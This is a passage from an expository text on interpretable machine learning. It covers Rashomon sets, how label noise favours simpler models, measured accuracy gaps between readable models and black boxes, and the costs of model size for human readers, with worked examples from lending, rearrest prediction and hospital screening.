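where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model errs on 24% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. If 250 trees in a class of 10,000 are within the margin, the ratio is 2.5%. Some classes have infinitely many members, such as linear models with arbitrary weights, and for these the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

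According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), interpretability and accuracy trade off when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and the size of the trade-off is the accuracy lost. Whether a simple model can match complex ones therefore depends on whether the Rashomon set of the complex class contains a simple model.

### How a large set comes to contain simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr consider a simple class of models that is part of a complex class. The complex class might contain every linear model with 50 inputs, and the simple class might contain only scorecards built from a few of those inputs.

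The argument requires two assumptions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close to each other must have similar losses. For example, the distance between two classifiers could be the share of cases on which they disagree. If a complex model is wrong about 20% of loan applicants and a scorecard gives the same answer for 98% of them, the scorecard is wrong about at most 22%, because it can add errors only on the 2% where they disagree. More generally, if the losses of two models differ by at most K times the distance between them, a simple model within distance δ of a good one has a loss at most Kδ higher.

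We can fill the Rashomon set with balls of radius δ that don't overlap. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so the ball contains a simple model. These simple models are all different because the balls don't overlap, and they are in the Rashomon set because the balls lie inside it. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of balls that fit into it, called its packing number. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls.

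If the closeness assumption holds, every good complex model has a simple neighbour. This includes the best complex model, whose simple neighbour is at most Kδ worse, however few other good models there are. A large set of good models gives more choice, so a bank with forty accurate scorecards can pick one that is also fair.

The size of the set of good models matters more if the simple models are scattered at random among the complex ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate that if 1% of a class of 100,000 complex models are good, 526 randomly placed simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best of them comes close to the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, 5,156 simple models are needed. Semenova and her colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random, and that most of their conditions are hard to check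 in practice.

Before searching for an accurate readable model, an analyst can run several standard methods, which is easier. If the methods perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set (the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) may be large, and the search is probably worth the effort. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in loan records from FICO, on which seven methods had accuracies between 70% and 74%.

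### What noise does to an error rate

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one reason so many data sets have large Rashomon sets is label noise, or randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether the police will rearrest someone within two years may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction.

In the simplest version of label noise, each outcome flips with probability r. Take a model that would err on a share e of cases without any flips. With flips, it is wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right before and the outcome flipped. Its measured error is therefore

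e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + e(1 − 2r).

At r = 0.25, a model with a true error of 5% has an observed error of 27.5%, and a model with a true error of 10% has an observed error of 30%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

Noise also makes error rates harder to measure. The standard error, the typical amount by which a measured rate differs from the true one by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an error rate p and n test cases. With 2,000 cases, it is about 0.2 points at 1% error and about 1 point at 25% error. If the analyst tested the two models on separate sets of 2,000 cases, the difference between error rates near 25% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

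Testing both models on the same cases greatly reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because only the cases on which they disagree affect that difference. If they disagree on 7% of the cases, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, so a gap of 2.5 points is clear. But a true gap of 1 point shrinks to 0.5. If the models disagree on 3% of the cases, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so noise can hide a gap this small in a test set of this size.

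How much the smaller gap matters depends on where the flips come from. If they come from events in the world, such as a borrower losing her job, no model could have foreseen them, and the better model gains only 2.5 points in practice. If they are clerical errors, the better model still gets 5 more cases in every hundred right, although the test shows only half of that advantage. Semenova, Chen and colleagues count both as label noise and cite estimates that it affects between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets. A hospital with many wrong diagnoses in its records should therefore be slower to conclude that a simple model is good enough than a bank with correct records but unpredictable borrowers.

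### From noise to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* explains in four steps how noise leads to simple models. The first step is that noise raises the variance of the loss. For a model with error rate p, the variance on a single case is p(1 − p), so the flips in the example raise it from 0.0475 (at 5% error) to 0.199 (at 27.5%). Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance also rises when outcomes are noisier in one group of people than in another.

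As the variance rises, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data. Suppose M models in the class have a true loss within a small margin of the best. With probability at least 1 − α, each of them satisfies

true loss − training loss ≤ (2/3n) ln(M/α) + √((2σ²/n) ln(M/α)),

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance among these models. With 2,000 training cases, 1,000 such models and α = 0.05, the limit is 2.5 points at the lower variance and 4.8 points at the higher one. An analyst can't calculate the limit for real data, because it depends on true losses that she doesn't know, but it suggests why noise makes overfitting more likely.

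A careful analyst will notice the overfitting when she tests her models on held-out data, and will switch to a simpler class. To simulate this, researchers added label noise to four real data sets and chose the depth of a decision tree by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on portions of the data left out of training. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased, as did the chosen number of trees in boosted ensembles, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

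Finally, a simpler class contains a larger share of good models. With ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 40 possible trees of depth one, 12,960 of depth two and about 850 million of depth three. The number of good trees grows more slowly, because most ways of enlarging a tree produce a bad one. Semenova and colleagues prove that the share of good trees, called the Rashomon ratio, falls with depth if each leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly and some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. In their calculations on 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more inputs. By the packing argument, the analyst who has simplified her class of models may then find an even simpler model that is about as accurate.

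Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, work out how much simplification to expect. Many algorithms for small trees minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With label flips, they minimise

r + e(1 − 2r) + λ × (number of leaves).

The constant r doesn't affect which tree minimizes the objective. Dividing the remaining terms by (1 − 2r) gives the objective for clean data with a penalty of λ/(1 − 2r), which is twice λ when r = 0.25. If λ is half a percentage point, an extra leaf is then worth adding only if it lowers the true error by a full point. This assumes that the analyst keeps λ fixed, but someone with more data might lower it. Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves were enough to match black boxes on eight data sets on rearrest and credit default.

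Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set even when the analyst changes nothing. Two models that each err on 2% of cases can disagree on at most 4% of them, but with error rates of 26% the limit rises to 52%, so good models can differ much more on a noisy task. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets and found that the number of good trees rose on average. Disagreement among the good models also tended to rise, except in two data sets that were probably very noisy already.

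The researchers say that the evidence for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. They measured loss mainly by the share of wrong predictions, and their results may not carry over to other measures. If large errors count for much more than small ones, a single outlier could determine which models count as good.

The size of the data set matters as much as the noise. The main term in the formula for overfitting depends on σ²/n, so more cases can make up for more variance. In the example, this term would be the same with about 8,400 noisy records as with 2,000 clean ones. A bank with millions of records may therefore be able to fit a complex model that would overfit at a small clinic, even if outcomes are equally random at both.

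### Noisy and nearly deterministic tasks

Rudin divides prediction tasks into two kinds. In noisy tasks, such as predicting rearrest, ozone levels or failures of electrical equipment, the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. In nearly deterministic tasks, such as recognizing a chair in an image, the inputs determine the answer. Complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she counts as deterministic, but in her view they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems and cannot do so. She likewise writes in *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity* that in many cases adding complexity to a model "simply cannot work". The calculations above support a weaker claim, that noise makes the benefit of complexity smaller and harder to detect but does not rule it out when there are enough data.

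Tasks without noise can also have large Rashomon sets. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the digits differ so clearly from one another. But Rudin and colleagues point out that the set can be tiny when a complicated function produces the outcomes without any randomness. A trained black box is such a function, so a simple model built afterwards to explain it by reproducing its outputs will usually lose accuracy, even when an equally simple model trained on the real outcomes would predict them as well as the black box does.

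Rudin also explains why Breiman saw a conflict where she sees none. His simple models were linear ones, such as logistic regression, and trees grown by CART, the algorithm he helped develop in 1984. A linear model cannot represent a risk of rearrest that falls with age and then levels off, but a generalized additive model can, and an analyst can still read its curves. CART uses rules of thumb to choose one split at a time, so it may miss a tree that is both small and accurate. Rudin says Breiman should not have treated CART's failure to find such a tree as evidence that none existed, though she grants that he lacked the computing power to search for one.

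Breiman's results fit the distinction between noisy and deterministic tasks fairly well. His forests were much better than a single tree at recognising letters but barely better at predicting diabetes. On handwritten digits, another nearly deterministic task, the forest cut the error from 17.1% to 6.2%. But it also cut the error from 30.4% to 22.0% on a glass data set. The high remaining error does not by itself show that the task is noisy, because the data set had only 214 samples in six classes and the errors may have come from a shortage of examples instead of random outcomes.

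### Objections and replies

An accurate simple model may exist but be too hard to find. For several kinds of readable model, finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Proponents answer that recent algorithms can list all the good small trees for many data sets, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient way to do so. But many of the listed trees may fit the data by luck. *REALITrees* (2026) describes a "combinatorial explosion of noise-induced hypotheses" as noise enlarges the Rashomon set. These trees may predict about equally well yet rely on different inputs, as Breiman's five-variable equations did. A bank can safely use one of them to predict default, but it should not treat that tree's inputs as the causes of default.

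The closeness assumption is most doubtful for raw pixels and text. Rudin and colleagues defend it for tabular data by noting that small trees can approximate larger ones and that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree, but that deeper tree may be far too large to read. The approximation results that Semenova, Rudin and Parr collect show how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. One result covers functions that, like trees, divide the input space into N regions and give one constant answer in each. For a fairly smooth target with d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many regions with one input, about a thousand times as many with ten, and 2²⁵⁶ times as many with the 256 pixels of Breiman's digit images. Real images may be easier to approximate than this worst case, but the theory gives no reason to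 expect that a short list of rules about individual pixels will be enough.

Proponents largely accept this. Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for noisy, high-stakes decisions where experiments on similar problems have confirmed that they perform well. They would allow exceptions where a model is always right, nobody needs a reason for its output, or an interpretable one is impractical to build. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead constrains the Rashomon set during training, so that training does not produce an arbitrary member of the set whose internal workings nobody can follow.

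Noisy outcomes can also follow complicated patterns. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction on the models an algorithm may choose and find that it may or may not reduce accuracy. The restriction can exclude the best model, but it can also prevent overfitting. Rudin grants that many noisy problems need more than a linear model, "but not much more". For example, hospital readmission is hard to predict, and on the pneumonia researchers' readmission data the additive model with pair terms captured nearly all of the best ensemble's advantage over logistic regression, though it needed thousands of terms.

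The amount of noise also depends on what people measure. Breiman described noise as the effect of unmeasured variables and argued that more predictors bring more information. If a lender obtained employment records that lowered r from 0.25 to 0.10, a true gap of 5 points between two models would appear as 4 points instead of 2.5. The new information might also change the true gap. A scorecard can easily include a line for losing a job, but a complex model may be the only kind that can use thousands of bank transactions.

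Rudin's experience suggests that readable models can lead to better data. When she worked on New York's power grid, engineers who could read her models found problems in the records, which she says made the predictions more accurate. Grid failures remained very hard to predict, and complex methods still did no better than logistic regression. Complex methods could do better in medicine if a scan nearly settles a diagnosis that doctors previously inferred from a few symptoms, because the task would be much less noisy and its new inputs would be pixels.

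## How large the accuracy gap is and when it matters

Theory suggests the accuracy gap should usually be small on noisy tasks. Researchers have measured it on many data sets, mostly tables in which each column has a meaning, such as age or number of late payments. Most of these comparisons found small gaps. Since 2025, however, neural networks trained in advance on large numbers of tables have become more accurate than the older black boxes, which has widened the gap with readable models. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existence of a trade-off as contentious.

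### Comparisons across many data sets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used models on twenty tabular data sets. They searched widely for the best settings for each model and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. An analyst who chooses an interpretable model may still lose accuracy on a particular data set.

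*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known public collection of data sets. The remaining gap can still matter. Suppose that always guessing the most common outcome is wrong in 40% of cases, the best complex model in 10% and a simple model in 13%. The simple model achieves 27 of the complex model's 30 points of improvement over guessing, or 90%, but it makes 30% more mistakes.

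The size of the gap also depends on which interpretable model the analyst tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. Nine predicted quantities, such as prices, on 137 data sets (regression), and seven predicted yes-or-no outcomes on 79 (classification). The study ranked these methods only against one another, so its results don't measure the gap to black boxes.

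In regression, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and symbolic regression usually did best. The EBM is a current version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, and symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. Billa and colleagues could also predict fairly reliably which method would do well from properties of the data set, such as how close to linear its relationships are. In classification, they found no stable ranking. The methods' results overlapped, and neither grouping the data sets by their properties nor training a model to predict the best method gave useful guidance.

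An analyst with a classification task therefore has to try several readable models before she can tell how much accuracy she would lose by using one. On the hospital readmission data, for example, the gap in AUC was 0.032 with logistic regression but only 0.001 with the additive model with pair terms. Trying more models takes more computing time, especially since the methods that search for very small models train much more slowly than the standard ones.

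### Networks pretrained on tables

An ordinary model for loan defaults learns only from the bank's own records. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a large number of other tables, many of them artificial. The bank gives it the table of past borrowers and the new applicant's data, and the network returns a prediction without changing its weights. It has no curve for late payments that a loan officer could look up, because it computes each prediction by applying millions of weights to all the past borrowers at once.

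Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, created a public leaderboard on which such networks compete with older methods. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks and have between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rate the methods on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one method's rating is d points above another's, it should win on a share of data sets equal to

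1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 91% for a lead of 400 points. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

When the leaderboard opened in June 2025, the EBM had 1,292 points and the best model had 1,569, a gap that implies the best model would win on about 83% of data sets. By October 2026, according to *TabAbax* (2026), the EBM had 1,254 points and the leader, a pretrained network called Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957, which implies a win on 98% of data sets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives slightly later standings, in which another pretrained network leads with 1,998 points. Developers of competing networks wrote both reports, but neither report ranks its developers' own network first.

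Elo ratings show how consistently one method beats another, but not by how much. The leaderboard therefore also reports reducible error, the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the best method for each data set replaced it. The table gives both measures as of October 2026. Every method except Kumo-Tabular is in its strongest form, a blend of several tuned versions.

| Method | Elo rating | Reducible error, classification | Reducible error, regression |
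|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

For yes-or-no tasks, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so these percentages can be roughly converted into AUC. If the EBM, an additive model, has an AUC of 0.850 on a typical task, its error is 0.150, and the best method for that task would lower this by 22.1% to about 0.117. By the same arithmetic, CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, would have an AUC of about 0.856, or 0.006 above the EBM. Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network, would have about 0.876, or 0.026 above the EBM. These figures are approximate because the averages also include tasks with more than two outcomes, which the leaderboard scores differently.

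In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. A difference of 0.006 fits that description, but 0.026 fits it less well. The table may also slightly overstate how well a readable additive model predicts, because a blend of several EBMs is harder to read than one. The EBM with default settings has a rating of 1,191.

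Other recent comparisons test pretrained networks against boosted trees but leave out additive models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score across 49 classification data sets of 0.854 for the pretrained network TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. Complex models can thus improve on older methods even on a noisy task such as predicting default.

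The advantage is less consistent in medicine. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical data sets, and each scores higher on four. TabPFN-3 leads on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) but trails on two intensive-care data sets (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). TabAbax's developers removed artificial tables with unpredictable outcomes from their network's training, and they warn that this may make it worse at noisy real tasks with weak signals, which are common.

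The results also depend on the choice of data sets. TabArena includes only tasks suited to a random split into training and test cases, while BeyondArena's 142 data sets include some that are split in other ways. On BeyondArena, the best network leads tuned XGBoost by 316 points, compared with 598 on TabArena, so its expected share of wins is about 86% instead of 97%. The BeyondArena leaderboard has no additive model, so it doesn't directly measure the accuracy gap. Gaps on images and text should be considered separately because their inputs are pixels and words instead of meaningful columns.

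### Rearrest, hospital falls and insurance premiums

A court or hospital can't learn how large the gap is on its own task from an average over many data sets. Rudin reports that the short rule list learned from Florida data predicts rearrest there about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool with more than 130 factors. The list uses only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences. CORELS, the algorithm that learned it, searches the lists it can build from a set of candidate rules and proves that none has a better combination of accuracy and brevity on the training data. The comparison slightly favours the rule list, because CORELS learned from records of the same place, while COMPAS is a general product. COMPAS is also secret but not necessarily complicated, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a large ensemble would do better. But *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for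 General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Wang and others that found interpretable and complicated models equally accurate at predicting rearrest.

With no accuracy gap between the rules and COMPAS, the court loses no accuracy by choosing the rules, and everyone can argue about them. A defence lawyer can object that the list predicts arrest for a man of 19 with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age. She can also check her client's age and record in a minute. If a clerk mistypes one of the 130 factors in COMPAS, the defendant may never find out that the mistake affected his score.

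In a study of hospital falls, a black-box model was more accurate than an interpretable one. Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals decide which patients are likely to fall using a scorecard of 18 yes-or-no items, including age, medication and mobility, with points chosen by experts. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) kept the scorecard's form and cut-offs but had an algorithm choose new points using data from about 34,000 hospital stays. They required that no item lower the predicted risk and that, within categories such as age, a higher level never receive fewer points than a lower one.

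The original scorecard had an AUC of 0.86. New points and 22 additional items from the patients' records raised this to 0.91. XGBoost, a black-box model, reached 0.94 with the same information. The new scorecard therefore closed five eighths of the gap between the original and XGBoost, and nurses could keep using a form they knew. At the lower cut-off, both scorecards caught 95% of the high-risk patients, but the new one flagged 33% of low-risk patients, compared with 46% for the old one.

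The remaining gap of 0.03 is hard to interpret because the models learned to predict a risk level that the researchers inferred from nurses' precautions, not falls themselves. Fewer than 1% of the hospital stays included a fall, and nurses take precautions with patients who seem likely to fall, so the records don't show who would have fallen without help. Patients counted as high-risk if, for at least half of their stay, they received six or more intensive measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in every three-day window. Those who received at most one counted as low-risk, and the researchers left out nearly everyone in between.

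XGBoost's AUC of 0.94 thus shows mainly how well it reproduces nurses' decisions about the clearest cases. Of the 498 stays that included a fall, 108 were in the low-risk group. XGBoost's advantage may partly reflect real danger and partly the practices of three hospitals. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also varied the threshold for high risk from four to eight measures, and report that the readable scorecard was more robust to these changes than XGBoost. As with the pneumonia records, treatment had shaped the data the models learned from.

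In insurance pricing, Laub and colleagues report that an interpretable model was more accurate than its competitors in most of their comparisons. Insurers have long used linear models to estimate claims, partly because regulators and customers want to know how a premium is calculated. The new model gives each input, and each selected pair of inputs, its own small neural network and adds up their outputs. An actuary can plot the curve each network produces, as with any generalized additive model, though the weights inside the networks can't be interpreted.

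Laub and colleagues express the cost of such restrictions in a formula. Training minimises

average prediction error + ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + …,

where each P measures how far the model departs from some requirement, such as a smooth curve or a premium that only rises with a given risk factor, and each ω sets how strictly the requirement applies. An insurer can increase one ω step by step and record the error on held-out claims, which shows what that requirement costs in accuracy on its own data. The cost may even be negative if the requirement prevents overfitting.

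The researchers tested their own new model against traditional actuarial methods and current black boxes, using both artificial and real insurance data. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons made to introduce a new model can unintentionally favour it, for example because its developers know best how to tune it. The same warning applies to the developers of pretrained networks.

### What a fixed data set leaves out

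Rudin, Chen and colleagues object that most comparisons of models miss any accuracy that people gain by understanding a model and improving its data. Benchmarks use the same data for every method and rank the methods by error, but in practice an analyst who gets a strange result corrects the data and trains the model again.

In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, for example, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and correcting data errors found by reading her models improved the predictions by more than that. Suppose a model gave old cables a lower risk of failure than new ones. An engineer would find this odd, check the records and perhaps discover that missing installation dates had been stored as 1900. No benchmark would measure the benefit of that discovery, because the test data would contain the same false dates.

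Cleaner data help every kind of model, though. After correcting the dates, the utility could train a black box on the same records and might gain another 1%. The grid project is therefore good evidence for building a readable model at some stage, but weaker evidence for using it to make the final predictions.

Black boxes can also help to find errors in data. An analyst can split the records into tenths, predict each tenth with an ensemble trained on the other nine, and check the cases where the prediction disagrees with the recorded outcome. She can also shuffle one column at a time. If shuffling the ward column makes a cancer-detection model useless, the hospital may have recorded the ward after the diagnosis, when patients with cancer had already moved. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined black-box networks for chest X-rays and discovered that the networks relied on text markers.

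Searching for disagreements works less well on noisier tasks. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes are recorded wrongly. A model that predicts the true outcome 99% of the time will disagree with 99 of the wrong records and 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so half of the cases on the analyst's list are real errors. If the best model is right only 75% of the time, the list has 75 wrong records and 2,475 correct ones, and only 3% of her checks will find an error. A doctor or engineer who reads a model instead looks for patterns that make no sense, and doesn't need accurate predictions for single cases to find them. Reading the model may also reveal systematic errors like the false installation dates, which can also mislead an accurate black box.

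### Working out whether a gap matters

Whether a gap in AUC matters depends on how it changes decisions. Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. A black box detects 90% of the 1,000 cases and a readable model detects 88%, with the same number of false alarms. The readable model therefore misses 20 more cases. At a clinic that screens 5,000 people a year, the same gap would mean one more missed case a year.

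The health service should first check that the gap is real. If it tested the models on 20,000 people, only about 200 had the disease, so a gap of 2 percentage points means the black box found four more cases. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

If the gap is real, the 20 cases have to be weighed against the risk that the black box has a hidden flaw that someone would have noticed in the readable model and corrected. Let p be the probability of such a flaw and h the number of additional cases that the black box would miss because of it. The black box then finds 900 − ph cases on average, and the readable model finds 880. They break even when

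p × h = 20.

If the probability of the flaw is 5%, the two models break even when the flaw makes the black box miss 400 cases. The break-even number is 200 at 10% and 80 at 25%. Below about 2.2%, the black box finds more cases on average however bad the flaw is, because it cannot miss more than the 900 cases it would otherwise have found.

A plausible flaw might affect only one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people with the disease also have asthma, and that the black box detects 30% of them instead of 90%. It then misses 60 more cases, so the readable model is the better choice only if the probability of such a flaw is above one third. The probability may be that high, since Caruana and colleagues found misleading patterns for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain in a single set of pneumonia records. The calculation treats all missed cases as equally bad. If the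 health service thinks it worse to fail a group that already receives poor care, it can count each of that group's missed cases two or three times, which lowers the break-even probability.

The probability p should include only flaws that other checks would miss, so the benefit of a readable model depends on how much more it reveals than a careful examination of the black box. Suppose the black box has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a doctor reading a simple model would notice it four times out of five. If the health service doesn't examine the black box at all, p is 16% and the break-even harm is 125 cases. If it instead tests the black box by changing one input at a time, it might find three fifths of the flaws, all of which the doctor would also have noticed. The doctor would then catch only another fifth, so p would fall to 4% and the break-even harm would rise to 500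 cases.

The choice also depends on how long a flaw lasts. The readable model misses 20 more cases in every round of screening, or 200 over ten rounds, while a flaw in the black box does harm only until someone discovers it. If the health service finds and repairs the flaw after the first round, it causes only 60 missed cases, and the black box is the better choice even if the flaw was certain to exist. If nobody notices the flaw in ten rounds, it causes 600 missed cases, and the break-even probability is one third again. A missed case may not be discovered until the patient develops symptoms years later, so a flaw could last for many rounds.

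## How many parts a model can have and still be understood

The screening example assumed that a doctor reading a simple model would notice a serious flaw four times out of five. She could hardly do that if the model had 5,000 rules. Whether someone can understand a model depends on what she wants to find out and on how many components it has, meaning the parts she must understand to follow it.

### What counts as a part

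A scorecard has one component per line, with its points, and a linear model has one per input with a nonzero weight. A rule list has one per rule, but a rule with five conditions takes longer to read than a rule with one, so an analyst may prefer to count conditions. For a decision tree, analysts can count either leaves or questions, because a tree of yes-or-no questions always has one more leaf than questions. A generalized additive model has one component per curve or heatmap, a tree ensemble has one per leaf across all its trees, and a neural network has one per weight.

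These counts are most useful for comparing models of the same family. Forty curves take much more study than forty scorecard lines, since each curve can rise, fall and level off.

Knowing a model's family but not its size tells a reader little about whether a person can understand it. Suppose a linear model predicts a disease from 20,000 genetic markers. If someone took five seconds to multiply each marker by its weight and add the result, one prediction would take about 28 hours. A neural network with two inputs and three units in its middle layer contains 13 numbers, and the same person could work through it in a minute or two. Lipton argues from this kind of comparison that a huge linear model or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. He concedes that people will disagree about what a reasonable time is, but he expects their answers to differ by only a few orders of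 magnitude because human cognition is so limited.

The linear model still has one advantage because each weight belongs to a single marker. The small network is simulatable but not decomposable. Each of its middle units mixes both inputs, so a person may be able to calculate the unit's value but not say what it means.

### Total size and the steps behind one prediction

A full decision tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, but it reaches each prediction after 20 tests. A rejected loan applicant could check those 20 tests in a few minutes, while an auditor who spent ten seconds on every leaf would need 121 days without a break. The 20 tests may not show the applicant whether a lower debt would have changed the decision, because it could have sent her down a branch she hasn't seen.

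*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), which proposes trees that use a curve at each branching point, notes that a prediction from an additive model depends on all its curves at once. Explaining one prediction therefore takes as many curves as explaining the whole model. In a tree of depth d, by contrast, a prediction involves at most d of up to 2^d − 1 questions. The paper limits its trees to a depth of six, so a reader follows at most six of up to 63 questions. This advantage of trees is smaller when most inputs are absent in most cases, as in the hospital readmission model.

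For a doctor who has a minute per patient, an additive model with 40 curves is decomposable but not simulatable, because she can't read 40 graphs and add up the values in that time. If she spent ten minutes on each curve, she could review the whole model in less than seven hours, which is reasonable before a hospital starts using it. A large tree is harder to review this way because the same input may appear in hundreds of places, and someone who wants to know how age affects the predictions has to combine information from all of them.

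### Making each component earn its place

The penalty λ that algorithms for small trees charge for each leaf works for any kind of component. The algorithm then minimizes

training error + λ × size,

where size is the number of components, so λ is the accuracy that a component must earn to be kept.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers and is considering three trees. The table gives the sum of error and penalty, in percentage points, for two values of λ.

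| Tree | Training error | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leaves | 26% | 26.3 | 27.5 |
| 8 leaves | 22% | 22.8 | 26.0 |
| 30 leaves | 19% | 22.0 | 34.0 |

The tree with 30 leaves has the lowest sum at λ = 0.1, and the tree with 8 leaves has the lowest at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, each added leaf has to correct at least five of the 1,000 predictions, or half a percentage point. Going from 3 to 8 leaves corrects 40 predictions, which is enough at eight per added leaf. Going from 8 to 30 leaves corrects only another 30, or fewer than one and a half per added leaf.

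The calculation relates the accuracy a task requires to the number of parts people have to read. If the bank needs an error rate of at most 20%, it must set λ below about 0.14 points and use the tree with 30 leaves. It should then test that tree on held-out borrowers, since some of the tree's advantage may come from overfitting. It should also ask its loan officers whether they can use the tree. If they can't, the bank has to relax one of its requirements or look for better inputs.

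A penalty can also miss a useful compromise. Suppose there were a fourth tree with 15 leaves and an error of 21.5%. No value of λ would select it, because one of the other trees always has a lower sum of error and penalty. A bank that asked for the most accurate tree with at most 15 leaves would find it. When the limit comes from the readers, for example because a form must fit on one page, it is better to set the limit directly.

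### Finding the best small model

Small models are easy to use but hard to find, because there are so many candidates. A scorecard that gives each of 20 facts a whole number of points from −5 to 5 can take 11²⁰ forms, about 7 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 20,000 years to check them all.

CART avoids this problem by choosing one question at a time, but it can fail badly when two facts matter only in combination. If borrowers default exactly when just one of two facts is true, asking about either fact alone may not improve the predictions, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing either question.

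Algorithms for optimal trees consider combinations but rule out most candidates without examining them. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the algorithm has already found the tree with 8 leaves, whose sum is 26. It can then ignore every tree with 52 or more leaves, because the penalty alone is at least 26 points. It can also stop dividing any group of fewer than ten borrowers. A leaf predicts the more common outcome in its group, so it is wrong about at most four out of nine borrowers, and correcting four predictions would not offset the penalty for another leaf. Asking about late payments and then debt picks out the same borrowers as asking in the opposite order, so the algorithm finds the best way to divide them once and stores the result to reuse.

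A scorecard made by rounding the weights of a logistic regression can leave out useful facts. If three facts each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they are worth more than a point. Scorecard algorithms can instead search the whole-number cards directly. For a group of cards, they first solve an easier problem in which points may be fractions. If the best fractional card is worse than a whole-number card they have already found, they discard the group. Otherwise they divide it, for example into cards that give late payments at most 2 points and cards that give them at least 3, and repeat the procedure on each part.

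Once such a search finishes, we can be sure that no model of the permitted form has a lower sum on the training data. People may still be unable to use the result, because λ adds the same penalty for every component, and people may find some components harder to follow than others.

### Which kinds of complexity slow readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the others mainly for failing the practice questions. The participants read sets of if-then rules about imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The rules recommended food in one version and medicines in the other.

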